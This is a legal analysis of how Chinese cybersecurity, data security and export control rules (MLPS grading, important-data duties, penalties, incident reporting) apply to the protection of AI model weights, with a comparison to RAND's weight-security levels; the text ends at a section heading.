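# How Chinese cybersecurity, data security, state secrets and export control law applies to AI model weights

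## Model weights and the layers of Chinese security law

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Four bodies of Chinese law are relevant to these files. Cybersecurity law protects computer systems, data security law protects certain classes of data, state secrets law protects information that an authorised body has classified, and export control law governs what goods and technology may leave the country. All four apply to mainland China; Hong Kong and Macau are separate jurisdictions.

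No Chinese statute in force appears to name model weights as something their holder must secure, so a lawyer has to check whether a general category in each body of law covers them. The closest thing to an express rule is Announcement No. 48, the draft export rules of October 2026, which name weights. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A separate question is why Chinese officials would want weights guarded, whether as valuable property or as a dangerous capability.

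### What is in the file

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. It combines those numbers with its weights through multiplication and addition, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. During training, the developer's software compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, defines weights as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. This report uses "parameters" and "weights" to mean the same thing.

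A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights at one moment. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and so that they can later resume from one or train it in a different direction. The finished model is also a checkpoint. A company that has trained a large model usually holds a series of these files, and the later ones are nearly as capable as the finished model.

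A user with suitable hardware needs little besides the weights to run a model. For example, in August 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights and configuration files of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The configuration files record the architecture (92 layers, for instance) so that freely available software can load the weights in the right order. A few lines of code then start the model, without the training data. APXML's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a hardware calculator, puts the weights at about 4,650 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Running the model takes a cluster of servers, but the weights fit on a single large hard drive.

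### Who ends up holding it

Developers can let others use a model without giving them a copy of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. Three arrangements matter most for the law.

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy them. The model is then open-weight but not necessarily open source, since the developer may withhold the training code and data and attach licence conditions. Publication cannot be reversed, because deleting the weights from a hosting site does not remove the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) pointed to many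 open-weight models that people had tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

A developer that sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, keeps the model's weights. The customer sends text to the developer's server, which runs the model and returns an answer. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a note on AI exports, points out that a foreign API customer doesn't receive the weights, the source code, or the ability to run the model independently. The developer can also watch for abuse and cut a customer off. However, a customer can still collect the answers and train a smaller "student" model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The student may acquire some of the original's abilities even though the customer never had the weights.

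When a developer deploys a model at a customer's site, a full copy sits on machines that the customer controls. The developer may keep the intellectual property and bind the customer by contract, but the customer can run the model without the developer and could copy it in breach of the contract. Jincheng Tongda & Neal therefore warn companies not to treat a change of ownership as the test of whether they have exported a technology.

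The same firm discusses two further cases. A Chinese company may load its model onto its own cloud servers abroad, where it still holds the weights but in another country. Or it may put a compressed, less capable version on phones and laptops, which gives many people a copy of that version.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese rules form a hierarchy, and a rule's rank limits what its makers can demand of a company.

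| Rank | Who makes it | What it can bind a company to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any duty, licence or penalty; only a statute can create a crime or authorise detention | Data Security Law |
| State Council regulation | The central government's cabinet | Duties, licences and most administrative penalties, within the statutes | Regulation on Network Data Security Management |
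| Ministry rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Detailed procedures for duties that already exist; on its own authority, little beyond warnings and limited fines | Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents |
| Catalogue | The ministries that a higher rule empowers | A duty set out in the higher rule, once an item is on the list | Technology export catalogue |
| National standard | Standardisation bodies | Usually nothing directly, unless the standard is mandatory or a rule refers to it | GB/T 43697-2024, on classifying data |

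Lawyers call the core of China's cyber and data rules "three laws plus two regulations". Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, whose China chapter is by the law firm Fangda Partners, lists the laws as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The regulations cover network data and critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, transport and finance whose failure could seriously damage the country. Separate statutes cover state secrets and export control.

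Notices and announcements rank below ministry rules. Ministries use them to tell companies how to carry out a scheme or what has just changed. In March and April 2025, for example, notices updated the requirements of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which grades computer systems from 1 to 5 and sets security controls for each grade. Companies take a risk if they ignore these documents, though in principle a notice cannot create a major new duty without a basis in a higher-ranking law or rule.

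*2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (Ministry of Commerce, 2025) is China's 2026 licensing catalogue for dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. In the notice issuing it, the ministry and the customs administration cited rules from most levels of the legal hierarchy, namely the Export Control Law, a State Council regulation on dual-use items, a ministerial order of 2005 and the dual-use control list. An exporter who finds a product in the catalogue can trace the licence requirement back through these rules.

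The technology export catalogue (the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export) has a separate legal basis from the dual-use regime. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) traces it to the Foreign Trade Law and a State Council regulation on importing and exporting technology. The commerce ministry, in answers to the press published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), cites Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as its power to draw up the list with other departments. According to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Ministries can revise a catalogue far more easily than legislators can amend a statute, and this one, which dates from 2001, was revised in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025.

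The legal force of standards is less clear. Chambers calls national and industry standards generally non-mandatory but useful as a reference. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes the output of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, as "binding and quasi-binding". These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a standard can affect a company's legal duties indirectly, through its regulator. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and a company does not break the law merely by departing from one. But Cory also reports that sector regulators must follow GB/T 43697-2024 when they build their catalogues of important data, and a company whose data appear in such a catalogue acquires legal duties.

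### The authorities

Seven authorities recur in every discussion of how these rules might apply to weights.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes network and data security rules, coordinates the other regulators and oversees exports of important data.
- The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, runs the MLPS, inspects companies and investigates crimes.
- The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports and keeps both the technology export catalogue and the dual-use list.
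- The Ministry of Science and Technology issues the technology export catalogue jointly with the commerce ministry.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, leads security reviews of foreign investment and supervises the National Data Bureau, which promotes the use of data.
- The National Administration of State Secrets Protection supervises how organisations classify and guard state secrets.
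- The Ministry of State Security investigates espionage.

Their powers overlap. The CAC is also a Communist Party body. Cory, a trade consultant critical of Beijing's data policy, stresses that it formally appears under the party's Central Committee rather than the State Council, so outsiders can rarely tell a regulatory decision from a political one. Its enforcement is often mild in form. Chambers lists informal enquiries, invitations to a private talk, inspections and orders to correct a breach, with only occasional formal penalties.

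Export questions can involve the planning agency as well as the commerce ministry. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry reviewed the deal first, and a security review under the planning agency then led to its reversal. Sector regulators also have a say, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises data security in industry and telecommunications.

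### What a law can do about weights

A law can require whoever holds a model's weights to guard them. The Cybersecurity Law imposes this kind of duty for computer systems. According to Chambers, every network operator must implement the MLPS, keep logs, install firewalls and intrusion detection, and plan for incidents. An operator with weak security can breach this duty even if nothing is stolen. The duty does not by itself stop an owner from publishing its own model.

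A law can also restrict sending model weights out of China. Operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, must store important data in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The technology export catalogue also restricts transfers abroad. These rules cover voluntary transfers, including a sale to a trusted customer, but do not cover copying within China.

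Finally, a law can punish the person who takes the file, whether a hacker, a disloyal employee or a foreign agent. Punishment comes after the loss and depends on finding the culprit. Such laws have rarely been publicly applied to model weights, in China or elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025.

Such rules can have two rationales. The asset rationale is that weights are valuable to their owner or to the state, so rivals should not get them. For example, a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training may fear that a competitor will copy its weights. The hazard rationale is that anyone who holds the weights could do great harm with them, whoever owns them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects this rationale when it warns that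 some models, even with safeguards, might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights.

### Three example files

Legal categories are easier to test on a definite object. Imagine a developer in mainland China that holds three files, all of them invented.

File A is an unreleased general-purpose model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and no outsider has a copy. It uses a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, so only 95 billion parameters are active for any one token. Alibaba's published Qwen3.8 model has the same total and active parameter counts, and uses 11 of the 512 experts in each such layer for a given token. The developer trained A on 40 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter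 per token. A is large by Chinese standards. In October 2026, ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, using figures from the research group Epoch AI.

File B contains the weights of an older model, which the developer has already published. The copy on the developer's server is identical to the copies other people have downloaded, and no order to the developer can recall those.

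File C is a copy of A that the developer has fine-tuned on 5 billion tokens of power-grid data. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, is routine. NVIDIA, the American chip company, offers software for adapting Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to specialized fields directly from the published checkpoint. C is distinctive because a regulator has listed its grid data as important data, a legal category. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) summarizes the CAC's broad definition of this category as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The developer trained A on 8,000 times as many tokens as it used to fine-tune C. C has the same number of weights as A, with somewhat different values, and the grid records are stored separately.

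## Weights as part of a protected computer system

The Cybersecurity Law applies to model weights through the computers that hold them. It imposes duties on "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. The law defines a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information under set rules (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2026). The cluster that holds file A is therefore a network even if no outsider can connect to it, and the developer is its operator.

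### What an operator must do

Article 23 requires operators to protect their networks from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and to prevent anyone from leaking, stealing or tampering with network data. An operator must defend against intrusion, name the people responsible for security, keep its logs for at least six months, categorise its data, back up important data and use encryption. Article 27 also requires operators to deal promptly with vulnerabilities.

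How the law applies to weights depends largely on the term "network data", which Article 76 defines as electronic data of any type that a network collects, stores, transmits, processes or generates. Training generates weights and the cluster stores them, so all three example files appear to qualify. The developer therefore has a duty to prevent the theft of file A even if no official has classified it or knows it exists.

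The duty is limited by territory because Article 2 covers networks within mainland China. If the developer loads a second copy of A onto its own servers in Singapore, Article 23 still covers the mainland cluster but, on a plain reading, does not cover the Singapore servers.

### The amendment of 2026

The legislature amended the law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. A new Article 20, on AI, commits the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The law firm Linklaters reads it partly as support for the industry and partly as a sign that regulators are more aware of threats specific to AI, such as attacks on machine learning models. The article by itself changes little for a company that holds weights, because it sits in the chapter on support and promotion,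 it describes what the state will do, and none of the penalty articles refers to it.

The higher fines matter more. Under the old law, an ordinary operator that neglected its security duties faced at most RMB 100,000, or about US$14,300, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a note on the amendment. Article 61 now has several bands for companies:

| Situation | Ordinary operator | Critical infrastructure operator |
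|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty | Warning, and possibly RMB 10,000–50,000 | Warning, and possibly RMB 50,000–100,000 |
| Refusal to correct it, or actual harm | RMB 50,000–500,000 | RMB 100,000–1 million |
| Severe consequences, such as large-scale data leakage | RMB 500,000–2 million | RMB 500,000–2 million |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | RMB 2–10 million (disputed) | RMB 2–10 million |

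Lawyers disagree about who is subject to the RMB 10 million ceiling in the last row. The Library of Congress applies it only to critical infrastructure operators and puts the limit for everyone else at RMB 2 million. *An Overview of the Developments in China’s Data Security and Important Data* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026) gives RMB 10 million as the maximum for business entities in general. The law's wording favours this broader reading, since the paragraph covers breaches by both kinds of operator and mentions critical infrastructure only as an example. But the example also suggests how serious the consequences must be, and stealing weights by copying them may not qualify because every system keeps running.

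The RMB 2 million band therefore seems to fit a theft of file A better. Copying about 4,650 gigabytes is a large leak by volume, but Article 61 does not define "large-scale", and an official might count affected people instead. Even the higher ceiling, about US$1.43 million, is small compared with training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The fine may worry the manager more than the company, because directly responsible individuals can themselves be fined up to RMB 1 million. A new Article 73 also refers to the general rules on lighter penalties, which Zhou and colleagues say can help a company that repairs the harm or commits a minor first offence.

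The amendment also widened the law's reach over foreign actors. The old text covered people abroad who attacked critical infrastructure in China with grave consequences. Article 77 now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and the police may freeze assets if the consequences are severe. Unlike the old clause, it would cover a foreign hacker who stole file A from a developer outside the critical infrastructure regime, though Chinese police may be unable to reach the hacker.

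Inside China, Article 29 forbids anyone to break into a network or steal network data. If the act is not a crime, the police can detain violators for up to 15 days and fine them up to RMB 1 million. Violators are also barred from working in cybersecurity management or key network posts for five years, or for life after a criminal penalty.

### Grading the cluster that stores file A

Article 23 also makes the MLPS compulsory. To find a system's grade, the national grading guide, GB/T 22240-2020, has the operator ask whose interests would suffer if someone damaged or broke into the system, and how badly. The answers lead to a grade:

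| Who would be harmed | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Exceptionally serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order or the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The operator applies the table twice, first to the information in the system, which someone might steal or alter, and then to the service the system provides, which might stop. The higher result becomes the grade.

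Suppose A is roughly as capable as models that rivals have already published, and the cluster is used only to train it. An outage would delay the developer's work. A theft would hurt the developer and its investors, perhaps very badly, but harm to companies never takes a system above level 2. Even a very high training cost therefore cannot put the cluster at level 3.

Other facts could raise the grade to level 3:

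- The cluster also runs a public service on which many hospitals or businesses depend, so an outage would seriously harm the public interest.
- It stores the conversations of a great many users. The grading guide puts big-data platforms with large amounts of personal information at level 3 or above in principle.
- A is good enough at finding software flaws that a thief could use it to disrupt public services, or to do some harm to national security.

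Level 4 applies if a compromise would cause serious harm to national security or exceptionally serious harm to the public. A could qualify if it could help an attacker disable a regional power grid, or if the armed forces or security services relied on it. Level 4 is rare and usually applies to systems such as power dispatch. Most large developers would probably end up at level 3, more because of their public services than their weights.

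A developer can grade separate systems individually. If it runs its chatbot on one cluster and trains A on another, the chatbot may need level 3 while the training cluster stays at level 2, which leaves the more valuable file behind weaker controls. The grading guide partly addresses this by allowing an operator to grade a data resource on its own and to consider the resource's size and value. A cautious developer could treat its weights as such a resource, but the guide does not mention weights and does not clearly require this.

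### Filing, building and testing

Once a system has a provisional grade of level 2 or above, its operator asks outside experts to review the grade, obtains approval from its sector regulator if it has one, and files with the local police. The police can reject a grade that looks too low. This is the main check on a developer that would like a lower grade to save money, but it depends on the officers understanding what the cluster does.

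Under the police notices of March and April 2025, operators must also survey their data, identify and address risks and vulnerabilities, and draw up and file a protection plan, according to Chambers. The survey is an obvious place for a developer to list its checkpoints. If it did, the police would learn where the weights are, which might not be clear from a description of the servers.

The operator then compares its system with the baseline controls for its grade and fixes any gaps, and a licensed assessor tests the system. The scheme's 2007 administrative measures require a test every year at level 3 and every six months at level 4, but they set no fixed annual test for level 2. A training cluster at level 2 could therefore go for years without an outsider checking who can open the weight files.

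### What levels 3 and 4 would do for the file

GB/T 22239-2019 sets out the controls for each grade, from door locks to staff contracts. Several of them would make file A harder to steal.

| Control | Level 3 | What level 4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Two-factor login, permissions that can apply to a single file, security labels on important files | Labels on all users and files, with access rules that the system enforces whatever the file's owner prefers |
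| Encryption | Encryption of important data in transit and at rest | Hardware modules for encrypting important communications and managing the keys |
| Audit logs | A record of every user's important actions, with protection against deletion or switching off the log | A record of exactly which user or program touched which object |
| Staff | Background checks, confidentiality agreements and extra agreements for key posts | Key posts only for people already on the staff, and no outside visitors in critical areas |
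| Network boundary | Limits on unauthorised outbound connections, and detection of attacks from inside | Data exchange with other networks only through protocol conversion or isolation |

If an engineer on a level 3 system wants to copy A to a personal drive, a general login to the cluster should not be enough to open the checkpoint directory. If the engineer has permission to open it, the log should record the access, and the boundary controls give the security team a chance to notice several thousand gigabytes leaving the system. At level 4, the engineer cannot bypass the labels by changing the file's permissions, and the system should have no ordinary internet connection through which to send the file.

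Encryption at rest protects weights against someone who steals a disk, but it does less against someone who takes over the running system, because the processors need decrypted weights to run the model. The level 3 rule also covers "important" data and leaves much of the judgement to the operator. The standard's examples are login credentials, important business data and important personal information. Weights surely count as important business data for an AI company, but an assessor used to databases may not ask about them.

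### A comparison with RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, starts with the weights file and the attackers who might try to steal it. It lists 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, from bribing staff to planting flaws in hardware, and proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to defeat a stronger class of attacker than the one before. The Chinese baseline also describes an attacker for each grade, so the two can be compared directly.

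| Level | Attacker in GB/T 22239-2019 | Attacker in the RAND report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual with very few resources | An amateur |
| 2 | A small outside group with few resources | A professional making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | An organised outside group with fairly rich resources | A crime syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A state-level or hostile organisation with rich resources | A routine operation by a leading state hacking unit |
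| 5 | Not published | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The RAND and MLPS levels look much alike, but RAND would have a developer choose a level by the attackers its weights are likely to attract, whereas the MLPS makes the operator choose by the public harm a breach would cause. File A might well attract a foreign intelligence service, which calls for SL4 or SL5, but the grading table puts its cluster at level 2, where the controls are meant to stop small groups with little money. RAND assumed that an SL4 attacker would have about 100 skilled people, a year and up to US$10 million for the operation, and that an SL5 attacker would have about 1,000 people and up to US$1 billion.

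The RAND report also recommends measures particularly suited to weights. It advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them. It recommends hardening the interfaces that programs use to access the weights, and adopting confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and isolates them from the rest of the machine. For the higher levels, it also proposes physical limits on how fast data can leave. Because weights are unusually large, a slow connection can make a theft take months instead of minutes. At 10 megabits per second, copying out the 4,650 gigabytes of file A would take about 43 days.

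The general Chinese baseline has no equivalent for most of these measures. It has no limit on the number of copies, no special outbound limit for weights and no general requirement to protect weights while a processor is using them. Backups increase the risk of theft, since each one is another complete copy of the model that could be stolen. The gap on insider threats is narrower than it appears in the table, because level 3 includes background checks and detection of attacks from inside.

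One advantage of the Chinese scheme is that companies have to follow it. A level 3 MLPS operator has to pay for a test each year, and the authorities can fine it for neglecting the results. RAND's levels are recommendations to developers, and RAND thought SL5 was out of reach without help from governments.

Neither framework has changed in a way that closes this gap. RAND published a short playbook later in 2024 that keeps its report's five levels. A Chinese national standard for AI computing platforms, published in August 2025, still refers to the 2019 edition of the baseline.

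### Newer standards on models and AI computing

The standard GB/T 45958-2025 (Ge, Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity technology*) applies to the hardware and software on which organisations develop and run AI, and took effect in February 2026. It covers identity management, passwords, logs, monitoring and audits, and gives separate responsibilities to the providers of the platform, the data, the model and the application. This separation helps when one company owns the weights and another owns the servers, a situation the MLPS handles less neatly. However, the standard is only recommended, and its contents list has no heading for the theft of weights.

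Another national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services for the public and has been in force since November 2025. According to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), providers must physically or logically separate the environment where they train a model from the one where they run it, to prevent data leaks and improper access. A hacker who breaks into the public chatbot should then not find file A on the same system. Providers must also monitor user inputs for attempts at data theft and back up their models so that the service can continue.

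These clauses take up only a few lines in a standard mainly about content. It calls for providers to keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering 31 types of risk in training data and answers. For models on phones and other devices, it requires content filters, logs and security patches, but the section on devices has no rule against extracting the weights. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have some of the most valuable weights, helped draft the standard.

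The most explicit text is CWDPA's *Technical requirements for data transmission encryption of edge computing AI models* (2026), a draft from a less prominent body, an association that promotes the development of western China. It has a chapter on encrypting models and preventing their theft. The chapter's headings include requirements to encrypt model files with SM4, check their integrity with SM3 and sign them with SM2 before distribution, all Chinese national cryptographic algorithms. Another heading covers model parameters. But the draft is of little use for A because it concerns edge computing, where models run on machines near the user rather than in a central data centre. As an association standard, it would bind only those who choose to adopt it.

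Security standards for AI chips may eventually matter more for file A. In January 2026 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide* lists memory units and the connections between chips among the components the guide covers. These components hold and carry decrypted weights while a model runs. The Cyber Security Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), a standard for the same kind of chip in data centres, took effect in May 2026.

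Weight theft still does not seem to be a leading worry among the people who run the MLPS. 马 (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, reported on the scheme's technical conference in Chengdu that January. His list of new problems from generative AI includes polluted data, prohibited content, misuse of capabilities, ideological infiltration, privacy leaks and intellectual property. Weight theft might fall under intellectual property, but he does not mention it separately.

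### When a developer becomes critical infrastructure

The strictest duties in the Cybersecurity Law apply to operators of critical information infrastructure. Article 33 names sectors such as energy, transport, finance, information services and e-government, and adds any other system whose damage, failure or data leakage could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. A company cannot determine its own status from this definition because, according to Chambers, the authorities for each sector designate the infrastructure. Under the State Council's regulation, they consider how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much harm its loss could do and how much it would affect other sectors.

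An AI developer's system could be designated because of the service it provides. If banks, hospitals and ministries all relied on one company's API, an outage might stop their work at the same time, and the regulator for information services would have good reason to designate the system. An unreleased model supports nobody else's work, so for file A the authorities would have to rely on the words "data leakage" and conclude that the theft alone could severely endanger the country. They could reach that conclusion about a model with dangerous abilities or great strategic value, but it would be a new use of a category that officials built around power stations and payment systems.

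Designation would help to protect the weights because the operator would have to set up a specialised security body, run background checks on people in critical posts, and train its staff. It would also have to assess its network at least once a year and send the results to its regulator. Most of these measures deal with insiders and neglect, which the general duties in Article 23 cover only in outline.

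A developer may also encounter the regime as a supplier. If a designated grid company wants file C on its own servers, Article 38 requires it to sign a security and secrecy agreement with the developer. Under Article 37, the purchase also needs a national security review if it may affect national security. The grid company then has strict duties for its copy, even if the developer keeps its own copy on a cluster at level 2 or 3.

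### Would the developer have to report a theft?

Since 1 November 2025, the CAC's reporting measures have required network operators to report incidents rated "relatively severe", the second lowest of four levels, or higher. A critical infrastructure operator has one hour to tell its sector regulator and the police. Other operators have four hours to tell the local CAC. They can add details within 72 hours and must submit a summary within 30 days of finishing their response.

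For most companies, the main test is how many people an incident affects. Chambers gives thresholds of 1 million people for a relatively severe incident, 10 million for a severe one and 100 million for the highest rank. The theft of file A might not expose anyone's records, in which case it would not be reportable under this test, even though the file is the developer's most valuable asset.

The developer would have to consider two other tests. The first is direct economic loss, which under the classification guidelines starts at RMB 5 million for a relatively severe incident. A is worth far more than that, but the thief copied it and left the original in place. The developer could argue that it has lost a lead over its competitors but no money yet, though a regulator might well disagree. The second test is the kind of data. A breach of important or core data is reportable whatever its volume,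 so the developer would have to report if the thief also took the grid records behind file C. If the thief took only C's weights, the answer depends on whether the weights themselves count as important data.

Downloads of File B do not need to be reported, because the developer has made it available to everyone. But breaking into the developer's server and replacing File B with a sabotaged version could be an incident, because the law protects the integrity of data as well as its secrecy.

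A developer that decided against reporting the theft of A to the CAC would still have to report it to the police. Operators must promptly report any incident that appears to involve a crime, and breaking into a company's servers to copy its files almost certainly does. The authorities should therefore learn of most thefts by hacking. However, the measures have no clear rule that the loss of a powerful model is serious because of what the model can do.

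### Does this law already require companies to secure weights?

A Chinese official could reasonably argue that a special rule for weights would add little. Article 23 already obliges the developer to prevent the theft of network data, weights fit the definition of network data, and the authorities can fine a developer with poor security before anything is stolen.

The law protects the system that holds a file, whatever the file is. It sets no requirements based on how capable a model is or how many copies exist, and the grade that determines the system's controls can stay at level 2 even when the model is one that a foreign government would spend millions to obtain. A developer might meet every requirement for that grade and still be easy for such an attacker to steal from.

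General duties still apply, and Chinese authorities do penalise companies for weak protection. After a data breach at the fashion company Dior in 2025, police found that its Shanghai subsidiary had failed to take adequate security measures, including encryption. Zhou and colleagues report that the subsidiary received administrative penalties, though it had also unlawfully sent personal information to France. Customers' data are covered by a detailed statute of their own, so the case is only indirect evidence of how an inspector would treat weights. But it does suggest that an inspector who found file A unencrypted and open to all staff could act under existing law.

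The claim therefore holds for basic security but not for security that matches the value or danger of a particular model. Article 23 also leaves the developer free to publish A. If the developer instead installs A on a customer's servers, the customer becomes the operator responsible for that copy, at the grade of the customer's own system.

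## Weights as "important data"

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, imposes duties based on the data rather than the computers that store it, and its stricter duties apply only to data that officials regard as important. If an authority classified file A as important, the developer would owe extra duties for it even if it were stored on a level 2 cluster.

### Are weights data?

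Article 3 defines data as any "information record in electronic or other form", in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The definition does not depend on who made the record or what it is for. To bring file A under the rules for important data, a lawyer would have to argue as follows:

1. Any electronic record of information is data.
2. A weights file is an electronic record, made up of trillions of numbers on a disk.
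3. The numbers hold information, because training adjusted them to capture patterns in text.
4. If someone stole, altered or misused the file, this could directly endanger national security or another of the public interests that define important data.
5. An authority has told the developer that the file is important data, or has published a designation that covers it.

The first three steps make the file data. A person cannot read a fact from a single weight, as they could read an address from a customer database or a voltage from a grid log. But this is a weak objection to treating weights as data, because an encrypted database is also unreadable and is still data.

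Being software or technology would not by itself exclude weights from the Data Security Law, which has no exception for either. Weights resemble software, because changing them changes what the computer does, and China has a separate licensing system for technology exports. But Article 25 of the Data Security Law provides for export controls on some data, so the legislature evidently expected the two systems to overlap. Officials in Beijing have also listed the source code of AI algorithms, which is software, as important data.

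The objection is stronger when a company wants to send weights abroad. Beijing's current list refers technical material subject to export control to the export laws. This could determine which office handles an export of A, but the developer would still have its data security duties inside China.

### Three classes of data

The law names important data and core data, and a national standard classifies everything else as general data (Huld, *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data*). The State Council's Regulation on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, defines important data (*Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, translated by Sabio, 2024).

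| Class | What belongs in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General | All other data | A security management system, staff training and technical protection, built on the MLPS for networked systems |
| Important | Data in a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety | The general duties, plus a responsible officer, yearly risk assessments and a security assessment before transfer abroad |
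| Core | Data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests | Stricter management under separate state rules |

The word "directly" matters for A. If a foreign competitor stole the file and used it to improve its own products, the developer would lose sales and China's economy might eventually suffer a little, but that harm would be indirect. The harm to the country would be much more direct if a thief could use A to disable a power grid.

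Hu Xiao, who heads the CAC's data management bureau, drew a similar distinction in 2024, saying that important data have national significance, "not corporate or personal significance", according to Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*. A high training cost is therefore not enough to make weights important data. But the company doesn't decide what has national significance. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who helped draft many of the national data standards, argued in 2021 that a company's data are often worth more to the country than to the company. He concluded that the state should judge their importance from above, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms*.

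A model that the armed forces relied on might qualify as core data, the category above important data, though the state secrets rules might then apply instead. Violating the core data rules in a way that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests carries a fine of RMB 2–10 million.

### Who decides

Regional governments and sector regulators draw up the catalogues of important data, and a national coordination mechanism oversees this work. Companies have to identify and declare their important data under the applicable rules. If the authority confirms that the data are important, it must notify the company or announce this publicly.

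No single catalogue of important data covers the whole country. Chambers calls the existing catalogues "spotty" because they are scattered across free trade zone lists, sector rules and technical standards. Regulators also designate data case by case. In the industrial sector, a company's declaration describes the data's source, purpose and use but need not include the data, according to the Jamestown Foundation. If the developer declared A this way, officials would learn that the model existed without receiving a copy.

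### What designation would change

The developer would have to appoint a person in charge of data security from its management team, with the right to report directly to the regulator. It would also need a dedicated security body to run drills, train staff and monitor risks. For types and amounts of data that the regulator specifies, the developer would have to check the backgrounds of people in key posts.

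Every year the developer would have to assess its risks and report to an authority at provincial level or above. The report has to cover where the developer stores the data, how it uses encryption and access controls, and what incidents have occurred. This would add a yearly check that the MLPS does not require at level 2, although the developer largely assesses itself. Neither the regulation nor the MLPS baseline limits the number of copies of a model.

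Designation would also restrict what the developer could do with A:

- Before installing A at a customer's site in China, it would have to assess the risks and the customer's reliability. It would also have to set security duties by contract, supervise the customer's compliance and keep records for at least three years.
- If a merger might affect A's security, it would have to report its plan for the file and the recipient's name to the authorities.
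- Before giving A to anyone abroad, it would have to pass a security assessment run by the CAC. It could then transfer the file only for the purpose, in the manner and on the scale that the CAC had assessed.

The last restriction would make it very hard to publish A's weights, because the developer could not name everyone who would download them or keep their use within an approved purpose. Selling API access to foreigners would be easier, since it transfers no weights.

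A company that neglects its duties as a handler of important data can be fined RMB 50,000–500,000, or up to RMB 2 million if it refuses to correct the violation or causes a large leak. For an unlawful transfer abroad, officials can also suspend the business and fine responsible managers up to RMB 1 million.

### The criteria in GB/T 43697-2024

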